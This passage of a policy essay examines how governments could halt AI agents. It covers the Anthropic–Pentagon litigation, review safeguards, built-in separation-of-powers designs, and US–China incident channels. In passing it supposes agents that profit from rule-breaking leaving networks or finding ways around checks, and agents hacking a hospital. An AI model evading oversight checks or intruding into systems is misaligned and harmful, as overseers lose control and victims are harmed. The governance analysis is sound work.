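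On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

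The courts disagree about whether this was political punishment. But even by the appeals court's account, officials used a security law against a company because it wouldn't remove limits on what its AI could do. A shutdown law worded as broadly could let officials threaten a developer until it weakened its safeguards.

### Would the usual safeguards work?

Published criteria would have helped in June. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. But the law that the appeals court applied was also public, and its broad definition left officials wide discretion. A criterion such as "agents have entered other people's computers without permission" would constrain them much more than "a risk to national security".

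Time limits do little harm when the danger is real, because officials can renew the order. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have made the department justify them once more. President Trump's ban on Anthropic was permanent from the start. A limit works only if somebody else reviews the renewal, because the official who signed the order will probably renew it.

**Appeals** are better suited to long bans than to short halts. Lin issued a temporary order in Anthropic's favour 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a court. In the payment example, 17 days would cost $850 million. The appeals court took 200 days to decide and refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the Pentagon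 obtains AI during a war.

An appeal also depends on judges' willingness to examine the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, and that one called the technology "a fundamental black box". A court that knows little about an agent will tend to defer to whichever official claims to understand it. Courts could reduce this problem by appointing their own technical experts.

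The "harmless error" ruling shows another weakness, because the designation survived even though the Pentagon skipped steps that the law required. A shutdown law could deal with this by making an order lapse automatically if the official doesn't give the company written reasons within, say, 48 hours.

**Compensation** is harder to get right. In the example of 20 halts, paying for the 19 unnecessary ones would cost the government $950 million, and that cost might make officials hesitate to order halts that are worth making. The government would do better to compensate bystanders, such as a pharmacy that loses its deliveries, and to pay the company behind the agents only if officials acted unreasonably. A small business harmed by a halt may need money within days, so an interim payment would be more useful than a lawsuit.

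**Split authority** reduces abuse but also prevents some necessary halts. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of necessary halts and 10% of unnecessary ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, they approve 81% of necessary halts and 1% of unnecessary ones.

A sensible compromise is to require further approval for longer pauses. A regulator could order a pause of up to 24 hours, an independent panel could extend it to 14 days, and only a court could extend it beyond that. The law would also have to stop the regulator from ordering repeated 24-hour pauses on the same grounds.

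### Institutions inside the network

Some researchers want to build the split into the agents' environment. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that a society must secure resources, pursue common goals, settle conflicts and preserve its values. Ruan divides these four tasks into 64 smaller functions and finds that the network around the OpenClaw agent performs at most 19% of them, or about 12. The network has plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

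The score depends on Parsons' theory and on Ruan's yes-or-no judgements, so the exact percentage means little. The broader finding is more plausible, because an open network has no owner obliged to provide a court or a police force. Ruan argues that such institutions are easier to design now, before the agents' habits become fixed.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a separation of powers for agents. One part of the system writes the rules for a task, a second carries out the task, and a third checks the result before the system releases it or does anything irreversible. In the shoe retailer's case, the third part could have compared the order for 100 cartons with the rule about 100 pairs and blocked the order much faster than a regulator could.

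The design would enforce its rules through programs on a blockchain, and if nobody can change those programs, a bad rule may be as hard to stop as Tornado Cash was. The design also runs on a digital token from the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, so the foundation has a commercial interest in it. The shopper who bought the $118 shoes by hand isn't a participant, and Ruan accepts that the paper hasn't yet settled when all the participants would regard the design's decisions as legitimate.

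Built-in checks are therefore a good first line of defence, particularly against mistakes that no company wants. They shouldn't replace outside authority, because agents that profit from breaking the rules can leave the network or look for ways around its checks.

### Whose values count

Both sides in the Pentagon dispute claimed to be protecting Americans. Hegseth said no supplier should have a veto over the military, which answers to an elected president. Anthropic replied that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons.

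The dispute over Anthropic's first claim is about what limits a democracy should set, and neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary should settle it alone. Congress could write the limits into law, and a company that disagreed could still decline the work. Tests can help settle the second claim.

Users should have the final say over effects on themselves, and the law should decide about effects on other people. A shopper who cares only about price should be able to tell an agent to ignore everything else, but if the country has banned shoes made with forced labour, the agent still shouldn't buy them. This doesn't settle every case, since people disagree about what counts as harming others.

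Countries disagree more deeply. Chinese officials can act against a service that departs from "core socialist values". If they could order a developer to stop a news-summarising agent everywhere, readers in London would lose it because of values they had never voted for. The same objection applies to the June directive, a US decision that took Fable 5 away from customers in Europe, who had no say in it. Orders should therefore normally apply only within the country that issues them, unless the agents are causing serious harm across borders.

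There may be some agreement about which harms those are. TechRound cites a survey by CARMA, a media analysis company, of nearly 6,000 people in 19 markets. Their biggest concerns about AI were cybercrime, hacking and fraud, ahead of misinformation and deepfakes. People can share these worries and still disagree about who should act, but most governments already prohibit hacking and fraud, so an international agreement could start there.

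### What exists between countries

No international body can order a company to stop its agents. Countries that join the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI agree to consider whether some uses need a ban, but each country makes that decision itself.

Demetrius Floudas, an AI lawyer at the University of Cambridge, told TechRound that the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, gave a mandate in February 2026 to begin work on an enforceable treaty. He thinks it could lead to an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The organisation's members don't include the United States or China, so a treaty among them wouldn't cover most of the leading developers. Even the IAEA can't order a country to close a plant, though it can inspect nuclear sites and report violations.

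The United States and China have agreed to a more modest arrangement, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026. It consists of a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference may matter if one side thinks the channel covers only the most advanced systems. The passages that announce the channel don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

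In November, before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, prevent misunderstandings and share ways of testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). That suggests the channel wasn't yet working. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which makes a shared shutdown authority unlikely while he is president.

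A working channel could still save time. Suppose agents run by a Chinese company break into an American hospital's computers on a Sunday. US officials could alert Beijing within minutes, whereas OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat unread for almost 36 hours. Chinese officials would then have to find the operator and decide whether to stop the agents under Chinese law. If they refused, the channel would give US officials no power to overrule them, and the hospital would have to defend its own network.
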